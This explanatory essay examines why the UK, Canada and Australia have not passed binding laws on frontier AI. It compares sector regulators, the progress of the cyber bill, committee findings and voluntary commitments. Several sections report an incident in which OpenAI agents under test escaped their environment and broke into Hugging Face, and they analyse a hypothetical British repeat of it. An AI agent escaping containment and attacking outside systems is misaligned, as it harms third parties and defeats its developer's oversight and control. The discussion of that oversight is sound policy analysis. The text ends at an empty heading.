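# Why parliaments that regulate AI by sector have struggled to pass binding laws on advanced AI

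## Advanced AI, binding law and regulation by sector

The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia are parliamentary democracies whose governments have each promised or drafted binding rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in recent years. By early December 2026, none of the three had put such rules into force. They leave AI mostly to existing regulators, such as those for finance, broadcasting and personal data, and for the most powerful systems they depend largely on the cooperation of the companies that build them. Some terms need defining before any explanation, because two people who argue about "AI regulation" may have different systems and dangers in mind.

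### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of developers make. A model is the trained software underneath a product such as a chatbot. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contrasts frontier AI, which can serve many purposes, with conventional tools that perform one specific task. On that view, a program that reads chest X-rays is not frontier AI, however well it reads them. The term is hard to define in a statute because the models it covers change over time, and a model at the frontier in 2023 is unremarkable in 2026.

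People use "catastrophic risk" to describe two dangers from these models. The first is misuse that could kill very large numbers of people. The Committee cites the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, on rogue actors' interest in AI for biological weapons. The second is loss of control, where a system acts outside its instructions and the people responsible for it cannot correct or stop it. People disagree about how likely either danger is.

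Everyday harms are more familiar, such as a recruitment tool that marks down women or a fraudster who clones a voice. The UK's minister for AI made roughly this distinction in a written statement to Parliament in October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). The statement listed deepfake fraud and the "nudification" tools that people use to humiliate and blackmail others, then separately discussed serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using other software, with little supervision. Cyber attacks belong to both categories, since the same skills can be used to empty a bank account or shut down a water supply.

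The two kinds of harm require the law to act at different times. If a lender's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, they can complain and a regulator can order the lender to correct the decision, but nobody can undo a pandemic. Loss of control may also begin inside the developer's own test environment, before there is any customer to complain. Miller recounts in *Cyber security* that in the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

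Anyone counting AI laws therefore has to check which harms they address. Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in June 2026, would legally require the companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly", according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). It includes measures against harmful content and crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. The duty would apply to some frontier developers, but it covers what chatbots tell their users rather than whether a model could escape its developer's control.

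### From company policy to statutory duty

A binding rule is a legal duty that a regulator or court can enforce with a penalty or an order. Much of what governments and companies call AI governance is not binding, and its instruments can be ranked roughly by how close they come.

Company policy is the least binding form of control because the developer that writes it can also change it. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the evidence showed that companies apply different safety thresholds and that each judges whether its own systems meet them.

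Developers can withdraw a voluntary commitment without legal penalty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with more than 100 technical specialists, relies on such commitments to test models before their release. Narayan told Parliament that ministers had been working with the developers and the US government to "retain" this access, and that AISI was now evaluating Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model. Ministers would not need to negotiate to keep this access if the government had a legal right to it.

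Guidance is advice from a public body. In August 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber-defence agency, urged organisations to limit what AI agents can access, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down (MLex, *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning*, 2026). Ignoring the advice is not an offence, but a court deciding whether a firm took reasonable care might well consider it.

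Codes of practice are harder to classify, because some are purely voluntary and others rest on an Act of Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a British bill to protect essential services, provides for a statutory code. *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, by the trade association ADS, describes the code as guidance on the bill and on the regulations it amends. Breaking a statutory code is usually not an offence in itself, but a regulator or court can usually take the breach into account when deciding whether an organisation has failed in the duty that the code explains.

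A statutory duty ranks highest and is fully binding. techUK's *AI is changing online shopping. Is cyber security keeping pace?* explains that the UK GDPR, the country's data protection law, requires any organisation that handles personal data to keep it secure through both technical and organisational measures. The Information Commissioner can fine those that fail. A statutory code binds only indirectly, and anything ranked below it is not binding.

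Frontier developers must already follow binding rules. For example, OpenAI has to secure its British customers' personal data, much as a dentist has to secure patient files. But the UK has no rule about the models themselves and what they can do. The Committee complains that the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance", and it points out that AISI is not a regulator. The MPs want a new regulator with the legal authority to test, delay or forbid a model before its developer releases it.

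### Sector-based regulation and horizontal law

Under sector-based regulation, a government leaves AI to existing regulators, each acting within its own field and statutory powers. A horizontal law is a single law that applies to AI across all sectors. The standard statement of the sector-based approach is *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a White Paper (a formal policy statement) that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government presented to the UK Parliament on 29 March 2023.

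The White Paper contains five principles, which the law firm Macfarlanes' *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation* lists under their exact names:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and obtain a remedy

The government asked existing regulators to apply them instead of creating an AI regulator. Taylor Wessing (2023) noted that these included the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, Ofcom for communications and the Health and Safety Executive. The government also did not settle on one definition of AI. Macfarlanes explained that experts had not agreed on one, so regulators would work out the scope for themselves.

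When a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan, the Financial Conduct Authority can ask whether the bank treats its customers properly, and the Information Commissioner can ask what it does with their data. This is point-of-use regulation, which governs how someone uses an AI system, not how a developer builds the model.

The government also chose not to write the five principles into statute, on the grounds that "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation". Mishcon de Reya's *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023) presents this reason as the best summary of the whole white paper. The law firm Wiggin reported that legislation might follow "when parliamentary time allows", to place a statutory duty on regulators to consider the principles consistently. That duty would have placed no new obligations on frontier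 developers.

Regulation by sector is usually contrasted with the European Union's AI Act, which was still a proposal in March 2023. LRN, a compliance company, described the Act as a broad range of mandatory requirements on those who develop and deploy AI systems in every sector. The contrast is fair, but whether rules cover every sector is a separate choice from whether they are binding. Rules for a single sector can be strictly binding, as in financial regulation, and the five principles cover every sector without binding anyone. A country could give its sector regulators legally enforceable new powers over AI, or pass a single narrow law on frontier models and change nothing else, and neither would look much like the EU's Act.

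### How a bill becomes law

In a Westminster system, which Canada and Australia adopted from Britain, ministers sit in the legislature and hold office for as long as the elected chamber supports them. They also largely decide which bills get parliamentary time, a power political scientists call agenda control. The cyber bill, which has become the main British vehicle for new law on AI agents, illustrates the effects of this power.

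A bill begins with first reading, a formality without debate. The UK government's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* dates this bill's first reading to 12 November 2025. At second reading MPs debate the principle, which they did on 6 January 2026, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A committee then goes through the text line by line and may amend it. At report stage the whole House considers further amendments, which a majority can defeat. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists several that the Commons rejected, including one for a register of hostile states, which lost by 258 votes to 151. After third reading the bill goes to the House of Lords for a similar sequence. The two Houses must agree on the wording before Royal Assent turns the bill into an Act, although the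 Commons can override the Lords on most bills after about a year's delay. Even then, ministers may bring an Act into force in phases.

The UK Parliament works in sessions, which usually last about a year. Each opens with a King's Speech, which lists the bills the government intends to bring. A bill left unfinished when the session ends normally dies, and its supporters must start again. The House of Commons can vote to carry a government bill over to the next session. For example, Parliament's page for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists two sessions, with a reintroduction at report stage in May 2026. No bill survives the dissolution of Parliament before a general election. Canada's proposed AI act died when a session ended in January 2025.

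Many Acts leave the detail to delegated legislation, which consists of rules that ministers make under powers the Act gives them. Parliament can usually accept or reject these rules but not amend them. This lets ministers update a technical definition without a new Act, which is useful for a technology that changes every few months. The objection is that Parliament grants these powers with little control over how ministers will use them. In the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* to the cyber bill, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones challenged a power that would let a minister use regulations to change the Act's own requirements for consultation and parliamentary scrutiny of the code of practice.

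Governments can also add to a bill while it is going through parliament. In October 2026 ministers tabled a new clause on AI in the Lords, and commentators disagree about how much it would do. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Miller, who works for a security firm and wanted a stronger bill, describes a power to gather information after an incident involving "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, with near misses left to voluntary reporting. On Smith's reading, Britain is close to its first binding power over frontier developers, but even she says the power would work through essential services, covering a developer because an energy company or data centre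 relies on its model.

### Three explanations for a missing law

At the start of December 2026 the cyber bill had still not become law. The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no dedicated AI bill (DLA Piper, *The King's Speech 2026*, 2026), although ministers had promised one in 2024. The Committee has asked for one in the next session. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for international guardrails to keep humans in control of AI, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* mentions no domestic AI bill beyond the cyber measures. Canada's government released an AI strategy, a social media bill and a privacy bill in June (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026). Its AI minister is seeking a global safety board (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). Australia's government proposed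 mandatory guardrails in 2024 and then went back to relying on existing law.

The lack of a binding law on advanced AI seems odd in Britain, where a government with a majority can usually pass what it wants and the votes on the cyber bill were not close. This reasoning is weaker for Canada, where the government that lost its AI act had no majority of its own, and for Australia, where governments rarely control the Senate. The lack of a law in parliamentary systems like these still needs explaining, and there are three quite different possible reasons for it.

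Inability means that ministers want the law but cannot pass it, perhaps because they lack the votes, run out of time before an election, or cannot agree on a text. A serious attempt that was blocked would be evidence of this. A government can have a comfortable majority on a cyber bill and still be unable to pass an AI law, because ministers must agree on what they want before they can whip anyone to vote for it. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a British government struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

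Ministers are unwilling if they could pass the law but prefer not to, perhaps because they fear losing investment or because voters care more about other things. In that case, they would probably promise a law without drafting it and give parliamentary time to other bills.

A government may decide to wait because it judges that a law passed now would be worse than a law passed later, or worse than none. Ministers may think that regulators can already deal with the problem, or that nobody yet knows enough to write a good rule. This can be a sound position, in which case the absence of a law is not a failure. But ministers who don't want a law at all also have good reason to say they are waiting. A government that is really waiting should be able to say what it is waiting for, and act when that happens. The 2023 White Paper partly meets this test. It makes a real argument about the drawbacks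 of acting too early, but "when parliamentary time allows" is a weak condition for acting later, because the government largely controls how parliamentary time is used.

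## What sector regulators can and cannot do about advanced AI

Britain's existing regulators have very little authority over an AI model until somebody uses it. Ministers who think Britain can wait for an AI law usually say these regulators can already deal with most of the problem. That is a good argument for everyday harms, but the regulators' limited authority makes it weaker for frontier AI.

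### The argument for regulating AI where people use it

The argument has four premises:

- The harm that an AI system does depends on how someone uses it.
- Existing regulators know their own fields better than a new AI regulator would.
- The duties they enforce are technology-neutral, meaning that they apply whatever tools a company uses.
- A new AI law would mostly duplicate those duties.

If all four are true, a government should close the occasional gap and otherwise leave the regulators to get on with it.

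The same AI model might help a tenant write a complaint and summarise a patient's notes for a doctor. A mistake in the notes is far more dangerous. A rule about the model would have to foresee both uses, whereas a health regulator can concentrate on one. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made this case on 25 February 2026 to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers. He said that the government regulates better when it can talk about particular harms, according to the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He compared AI to the internet rather than to medicine, and called it "a general-purpose way of analysing large volumes of data". The Labour MP Dame Chi Onwurah replied that AI might not be radically new as a technology, but its impacts are.

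Some harms begin before a model has any users. On 29 November 2026 AISI wrote to the prime minister that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models". *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), published by Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, records Burnham reading this out. Building models this way is also a use of AI, but it happens inside the developer's offices, where no sector regulator has a reason to look. Other harms do need a user but are much easier to prevent at the source. In a Commons debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced more than 3 million sexualised images. If the developer can make the model refuse such requests, that is far more practical than pursuing everyone who makes them.

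The government replies that it acts when it finds a specific gap. Narayan gave the committee two examples. Some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, so ministers took a power to bring them under it. Ministers also decided to make developers criminally liable for models that can create child sexual abuse material. Filling gaps this way is sensible when the harm is known. But the second measure applies to the people who build models, so the government already accepts that point-of-use rules are sometimes not enough.

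The usefulness of regulating AI by use also depends on which harms ministers have in mind. It is a reasonable answer to harms people experience now, but it offers little against the risk of AI building better AI without human involvement. In February Narayan welcomed a shift in international discussions away from "abstract, very long-term questions" and towards what people experience now. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI building better AI without human involvement had come much closer in recent months.

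There is good evidence that regulators in some sectors know their fields. Dr Mary-Ann Stephenson chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law in Great Britain. She told the human rights committee that healthcare is well regulated, so her staff can work with health regulators who already understand the setting. A single AI regulator might lose that knowledge. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, point out that healthcare and legal services use AI in very different ways, so a central body could end up with one set of rules that suits neither.

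Other fields have no regulator. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told the same committee in October 2025 that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". In that transcript, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), he lists recruitment, employment and much of the public sector, including benefits and tax, as areas without a regulator. Stephenson gave the example of the tax authority, HMRC, which used AI to find people who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases it flagged, the claimants had not permanently left.

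Finance has regulators, but their knowledge of banking doesn't settle what to do about AI. In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee reported that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England rely on their existing rules to supervise AI. According to The Independent's *UK financial system 'may not be prepared enough for major AI-related incidents'*, the MPs found that this gives firms "little practical clarity" about how the rules apply. More than 75% of British financial firms were using AI by then. The government is trying to build up expertise. Narayan mentioned a new fund to improve regulators' AI capability, and said that AISI shares what it learns with Ofcom. That should help regulators understand the systems in their own fields, though it gives them no authority outside those fields.

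Technology-neutral law is probably the strongest part of the government's case. A lender that discriminates breaks the Equality Act whether a neural network or a clerk made the decision. Narayan said that the same liabilities apply to AI as to linear regression, a simple statistical method of fitting a line to data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) agrees up to a point, telling the committee that the privacy problems are complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

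But a technology-neutral law still has to specify whom it binds. The Online Safety Act applies to services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography providers. A chatbot that did none of these things was outside it, however harmful its answers. The Human Rights Act binds public bodies, not private companies. Some duties are also hard to carry out. For example, people have a right to have their personal data deleted, but a developer cannot simply delete what a trained model learned about one person, and has to rely on filters that block the answer. In a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*, an MP who used to work for Ofcom argued that existing enforcement assumes a human provider whose work can be audited. Ministers can keep closing such gaps as they find them, and law has often dealt with new technology this way, but somebody has to look for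 the gaps. Narayan told the committee that he had not seen a single review of them across government.

A new AI regulator could also duplicate the work of existing ones. If it had authority over lending software, a bank might have to answer to it, the FCA and the ICO about the same refused loan. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, told the committee that he would want any coordinating body to leave the matters Ofcom understands to Ofcom. Stephenson said the government should first fund the existing regulators properly. In May 2024, the Commons science committee had also said, with some qualification, that the sectoral approach was right, according to Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

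Duplication is a real drawback of a horizontal law, but it is a poor objection to a narrow law on frontier models, because a duty to keep a model contained during testing would not overlap with anything the FCA or Ofcom does. The government replies that AISI already tests models before release, although only with the developers' agreement. Ministers have not ruled out going further. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

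### The limits of a regulator's statute

A statutory regulator has only the powers that Parliament gives it. If it goes beyond them, the company affected can ask a court to cancel its decision. Suppose an Ofcom engineer became convinced that a new model could help people attack the power grid. Ofcom could warn the government, but even with a larger budget or better evidence it could not order the developer to hold the model back, because the Online Safety Act covers content on certain services.

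Some limits on a regulator's powers are deliberate. Breeze explained that Ofcom cannot act against misinformation that is legal and not covered by the Act's protections for children, because Parliament considered this when it passed the Act and decided against it. Other limits exist because nobody thought about the issue when the law was passed. Breeze described "edge cases" in which a new AI product turns out, on investigation, to be just outside Ofcom's remit.

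Timing also limits what regulators can do, because most British regulators check compliance after a product is available. The company decides for itself that the product is lawful and releases it, and the regulator investigates if something seems wrong. Lawyers call this *ex post* regulation. Under an *ex ante* approval regime, the company may not sell the product until a regulator agrees. For example, the manufacturer of a new medicine must show that the drug is safe and effective before it gets a licence.

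Checking a product after release and approving it beforehand differ mainly in who must supply the evidence and what happens to people in the meantime. A regulator that checks afterwards must find evidence of harm, and people may get hurt before it does. When approval is required first, the company must supply evidence of safety, and people go without a product that may have been safe. Requiring approval would be unreasonable for a chatbot that gives wrong opening hours, but the case for it is much stronger when a system could cause irreversible damage.

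Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer on the human rights committee, thinks AI resembles medicines, which are also big business and can do enormous good and a lot of damage. Breeze said the choice of comparison is central. If AI is like electricity, it makes sense to leave it to the regulators of the fields where people use it, but if it is like a drug, it needs its own regulator. Both comparisons can be right for different systems, which is a reason to treat a frontier model differently from a program that sorts CVs.

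### The evidence to the human rights committee

When Chakrabarti asked Narayan which UK regulators can block an AI system if they find serious risks in its design, Narayan did not name one. He said the main thing that came to mind was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions an organisation must meet before it lets software make certain decisions about people on its own. In many other areas, he said, regulators assess compliance afterwards.

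The example is weak because the conditions apply to decisions, such as refusing a benefit claim, and not to the release of a model. The same Act relaxed the earlier rules. Chakrabarti said the old restrictions now apply only to the most sensitive personal data. Narayan answered that people keep the protections that matter, because they must still be told about an automated decision and can contest it or ask for a human to step in.

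Three regulators had given evidence three weeks earlier, on 4 February, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) records. Chakrabarti asked whether any of them could give or refuse prior approval for a new AI product. Stephenson said that the EHRC could not. William Malcolm of the ICO said that organisations must consult his office about some high-risk uses of personal data, but "we have no veto as such". Breeze said that Ofcom's powers apply where companies deploy AI and that it has none further upstream. When Chakrabarti put this to Narayan, he did not dispute it, and said that AISI's testing gives Britain an unusual ability to assess models in advance.

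The regulators described themselves as having some power to act. Malcolm said that the ICO has the powers it needs where personal data are involved, and that it was about to gain powers to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. Ofcom can levy large fines. It can also ask a court to make internet providers restrict access to a service, although it had not yet done so. Malcolm argued that the ICO is often most effective when it works with engineers early, before any law has been broken. This may prevent a good deal of harm by influencing design, but a developer can ignore the ICO's advice as long as it complies with data protection law.

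Money was the bigger complaint at that hearing. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 UK regulators with remits that touch on AI, none of them dedicated to it. Their resources vary widely. Ofcom told the committee it employs about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. In 2012 the government set the EHRC's budget at £17.1 million, the minimum it needed to do its legal duties, and had not raised it since. Stephenson put the cut at 35% over ten years, presumably after inflation, though she expected a small increase for the coming year. The figures in WSOC-TV's report imply that AISI, which has no power to give orders, receives around $80 million a year, more than three times the EHRC's budget.

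A regulator's small budget affects people who need its help to enforce their rights. Stephenson described an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because the facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, failed to recognise him. The Equality Act covered his case, but he could not have afforded to bring it without the EHRC's help. The government had promised to talk to regulators about their future needs before its spending review, but Stephenson said it never did so with the EHRC.

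Coordination is another difficulty. Ofcom, the ICO, the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) share their work on AI through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, but at least nine of the 13 regulators are not members. Breeze thought four members was about right, partly because a larger group is harder to coordinate. His concern is reasonable, but a system that depends on 13 regulators applying the same principles needs some way for all of them to compare their approaches.

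The committee reported on 14 September 2026. According to Mondaq's summary, it concluded that existing law is not fit for purpose because it applies mostly when an organisation deploys AI, which puts the burden on the deployer rather than the developer. It also found that regulators cannot test a system before release or block its release if the risks are unacceptable. The committee recommended an AI bill covering all sectors, with heavier duties for riskier systems. It wanted to ban some uses, such as subliminal manipulation, and restrict the development of very powerful systems. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that a single independent body would oversee AI companies and could impose sanctions. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who now chairs the committee, said that no country has an approach that is fit for purpose.

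The finding about powers is hard to dispute, since the regulators said much the same and the minister did not contradict them. The remedy is more debatable. None of the three regulators asked for a horizontal law or a single AI regulator, and the ICO thought it could manage with existing law. A bill covering both CV software and frontier models would also take a long time to draft, as Ludlam and colleagues note, and could not help with harms already happening. A human rights committee will naturally look at every sector, but someone worried mainly about catastrophic risk could accept its finding on pre-release power and still prefer a much shorter bill.

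### If a British laboratory had run the Hugging Face test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The human rights committee's report cited the incident as evidence that AI systems can override their instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. OpenAI is an American company, so British regulators were unlikely to take the lead. But suppose a London laboratory had run the test with the same result.

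The ICO would have had the best chance of knowing about it beforehand. Under the UK GDPR, an organisation that plans a high-risk use of personal data must first assess the risks and consult the ICO if it cannot reduce them. But a test of hacking skills on dummy targets may involve no personal data, in which case the laboratory would have nothing to report. Afterwards, the ICO's powers would depend on what the agents took. If they copied the details of Hugging Face's users, the ICO could investigate, order the laboratory to stop using the data and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If they took only software, data protection law would barely apply.

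Ofcom could not have acted before the test, because a private experiment is not a service that the Online Safety Act covers. It could have done little more afterwards. Hugging Face lets users share files, so it may have duties under the Act, but these concern illegal content and the protection of children. Ofcom also enforces security rules for telecoms networks, so if the agents had broken into one, Ofcom could have asked its operator about the network's defences, but not the laboratory about its test.

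The FCA has no general authority over an AI laboratory either. One possible route is the critical third parties regime, which allows the FCA and the Bank of England to investigate technology companies that the financial system depends on. The Treasury chooses which companies to include, and by January 2026 it had chosen none, according to CoinGeek's *UK's AI approach in finance risks harm to consumers and systems*. Even if the Treasury had included the laboratory, an internal test would probably fall outside the regime, which covers the services that a company supplies to finance. After the break-in, the FCA could ask British banks whether they used anything from Hugging Face and whether it was still safe.

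The CMA deals with mergers, abuse of market power and the unfair treatment of consumers, so a dangerous experiment would fall outside its remit. If the laboratory had told its customers that its agents could not escape, the CMA might afterwards pursue it for making a misleading claim, but not for the cyber attack itself.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency is used to approving products in advance, but software counts as a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. A general-purpose model has no such purpose while its developer is testing whether it can hack, so the agency would have no role at any stage.

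The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. It applies to attacks from Britain on computers abroad, so the location of Hugging Face's servers would not matter. But a prosecutor must show that a person intended to get into the computer and knew that they had no permission. That would be difficult, because an agent is not a person in law and the engineers may have intended only an attack on a dummy target. The Act also covers reckless damage to computers, but the accused must still have known that what they did was unauthorised. The police would have a better case if staff saw the agents attacking a real company and let them carry on.

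Prosecutors could instead use the Data Protection Act 2018, which makes it an offence to obtain personal data recklessly without the consent of the organisation that controls them. A laboratory that ignored an obvious danger might therefore be guilty even if nobody planned the theft, but again only if the agents took personal data. Before the test, the police could not have acted without a reason to suspect a crime.

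The Health and Safety Executive, which is outside this group, has a power that looks more relevant. It can order a business to stop an activity that risks serious personal injury before anyone is hurt. That power does not cover a break-in at a software company, but it might cover a test in which agents controlled laboratory equipment and dangerous chemicals.

Hugging Face could also sue the laboratory. Narayan reminded the human rights committee that people who suffer loss through AI can seek compensation under contract or negligence law. Hugging Face would have to prove that the laboratory owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, perhaps by using a test environment that other experts considered unsafe. The prospect of a large payout would give laboratories a reason to be careful, though it would have less effect on a small company that could not pay for the damage its agents did.

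British authorities would therefore have several ways to respond to stolen personal data, but almost none to respond to the failure that mattered, the agents' escape. No regulator would have known the test was happening or been able to set conditions for it. If the new clause in the cyber bill passes, it might help officials find out what went wrong, but it would be much less useful for preventing it.

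### The ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began its hearings on AI safety on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth*, identified ten gaps. For each gap, the table shows what more money for regulators could do and what a new law would have to add.

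| Gap | Would more money close it? | What new law would add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No definition of unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | No | Limits that developers must respect |
| 2. No statutory access to models | No | A right to examine a model before release |
| 3. No independent verification of safety claims | Partly, by paying for more evaluators | A duty to give evaluators proper access |
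| 4. Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | No | Enforceable rules on containment |
| 5. No required safety evidence before release | No | A duty to produce an assessment that outsiders can check |
| 6. No mandatory incident reporting | Partly, by paying staff to analyse voluntary reports | A duty to report incidents and near misses |
| 7. No power to restrict or halt a system | No | A power to pause, delay or forbid |
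| 8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No | Stricter conditions before such a release |
| 9. Inadequate liability and redress | Partly, by helping people to bring claims | Clear rules on which company is responsible |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | No | Safe channels and protection from retaliation |

More money would help noticeably with only three of these gaps and would not fully close any of them. In February, by contrast, the regulators talked more about staff and budgets than about powers, but the two sets of witnesses were discussing different things. Twice the budget could let the EHRC help many more people like the Uber Eats driver, whose rights were already in law, but it would not let the EHRC inspect a test environment. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that regulators need more funding, expertise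 and powers together, and that a narrow bill on frontier safety should come with a plan for everything else.

The first gap is a political decision about how much risk of, say, a serious cyber attack the public should tolerate in return for a more useful model. The Society for Computers & Law (SCL) reports that the MPs want ministers to make that decision instead of each developer, with AISI supplying the technical evidence and a regulator enforcing the result. This may be the hardest gap to close, because a minister who sets a threshold can be blamed if it proves wrong.

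Gaps two to five and gap seven would all have mattered in the imaginary London test. An official with a right of access could have examined the agents before the laboratory gave them difficult tasks. An independent evaluator might have found the weakness in the test environment. A containment rule would have made the laboratory legally responsible for keeping the agents inside, regardless of what they took after escaping. Whether any of this would have worked depends on how good the inspectors were. The MPs' proposed regulator could pause high-risk training and testing as well as block a release, so it could act before the laboratory offered a product to the public.

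The gap about irreversible release concerns open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. A company can switch off a chatbot it runs itself if it proves dangerous, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. After-the-fact regulation fails here because, by the time a regulator has its evidence, it may have no useful order left to give. However, the Committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more of these models. A British rule might stop a British laboratory from publishing one while people in Britain went on downloading similar models from abroad.

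Whistleblowers may need less new law than the table suggests. Existing employment law already protects workers who report a crime or a danger to someone's health and safety, and ministers don't need a new Act to add to the list of bodies that may receive such reports. But according to SCL, former employees described contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from speaking. And if the law doesn't require a laboratory to contain its agents, an engineer who reports poor containment cannot point to a broken rule.

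The MPs think one law would not be enough, so they recommend combining five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal offences for misuse and an international convention. That is a lot to ask of a government that has not yet published an AI bill, and ministers could reasonably object that some of it would recreate the overlap that sector-based regulation avoids. A much smaller bill could include the powers to inspect, impose conditions on testing and stop a release.

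Burnham set out four guardrails when he appeared before senior MPs on 30 November. Humans must be able to control AI and intervene, developers must be open with governments and the public, independent experts must oversee the technology, and bad actors must not get hold of it. Byrne wrote that many of these principles came from his committee's report. According to WSOC-TV, Burnham is pursuing them through the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which he wants to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. The MPs had warned that work on an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

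## Voluntary commitments and government testing in place of law

No British regulator can require developers to submit a frontier model for examination before its release, so the government relies on them to let AISI test it voluntarily. This arrangement dates from the 2023 Bletchley summit. Canada and Australia adopted voluntary rules at around the same time, and both governments intended binding ones to follow.

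### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Rishi Sunak's government became more worried about frontier AI soon after it published its White Paper. Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, later told a parliamentary committee that the paper had stressed innovation "perhaps at the expense of safety" in its tone, but insisted that it had not done so in its content, according to a UK Parliament transcript. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early access to their models. Shortly before the summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out practices that developers might consider adopting.

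At Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration that said frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and committed them to work together on it. A smaller group of governments, without China, then agreed with leading developers that governments should help to test new models before release. Sunak launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, to do this for Britain. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that he still says companies can't be left to "mark their own homework". But a developer that refuses a test breaks no law, and the governments at Bletchley did not agree on any penalty for refusing.

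The companies were more specific at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, later 20, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that defined an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. By the spring of 2025 about a dozen had published a framework. The weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has stayed below them.

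Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing details of its safety testing. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its international pledges, TIME reported. Google said it was keeping them. No court or regulator had the authority to decide who was right, so the dispute went unresolved.

Canada's voluntary code, published in September 2023, covers advanced generative AI. Its early signatories were mostly Canadian companies, such as Cohere, BlackBerry and Telus. They promised to assess risks, test their systems for weaknesses and have people oversee them. The government meant the code to apply until its AI act became law, but Parliament never passed the act. The code sets no penalty for signatories that ignore it.

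Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard of September 2024 set out ten "guardrails", such as testing systems and keeping records, that any organisation could follow without signing a commitment. Nine of them matched the mandatory guardrails that the government was consulting on at the same time. In October 2025 the government replaced the standard with shorter guidance.

A company that advertises its compliance with a voluntary code and then ignores it might be misleading its customers, which is unlawful in all three countries. But that prohibition does not stop a company from openly dropping a commitment.

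### How AISI tests a model

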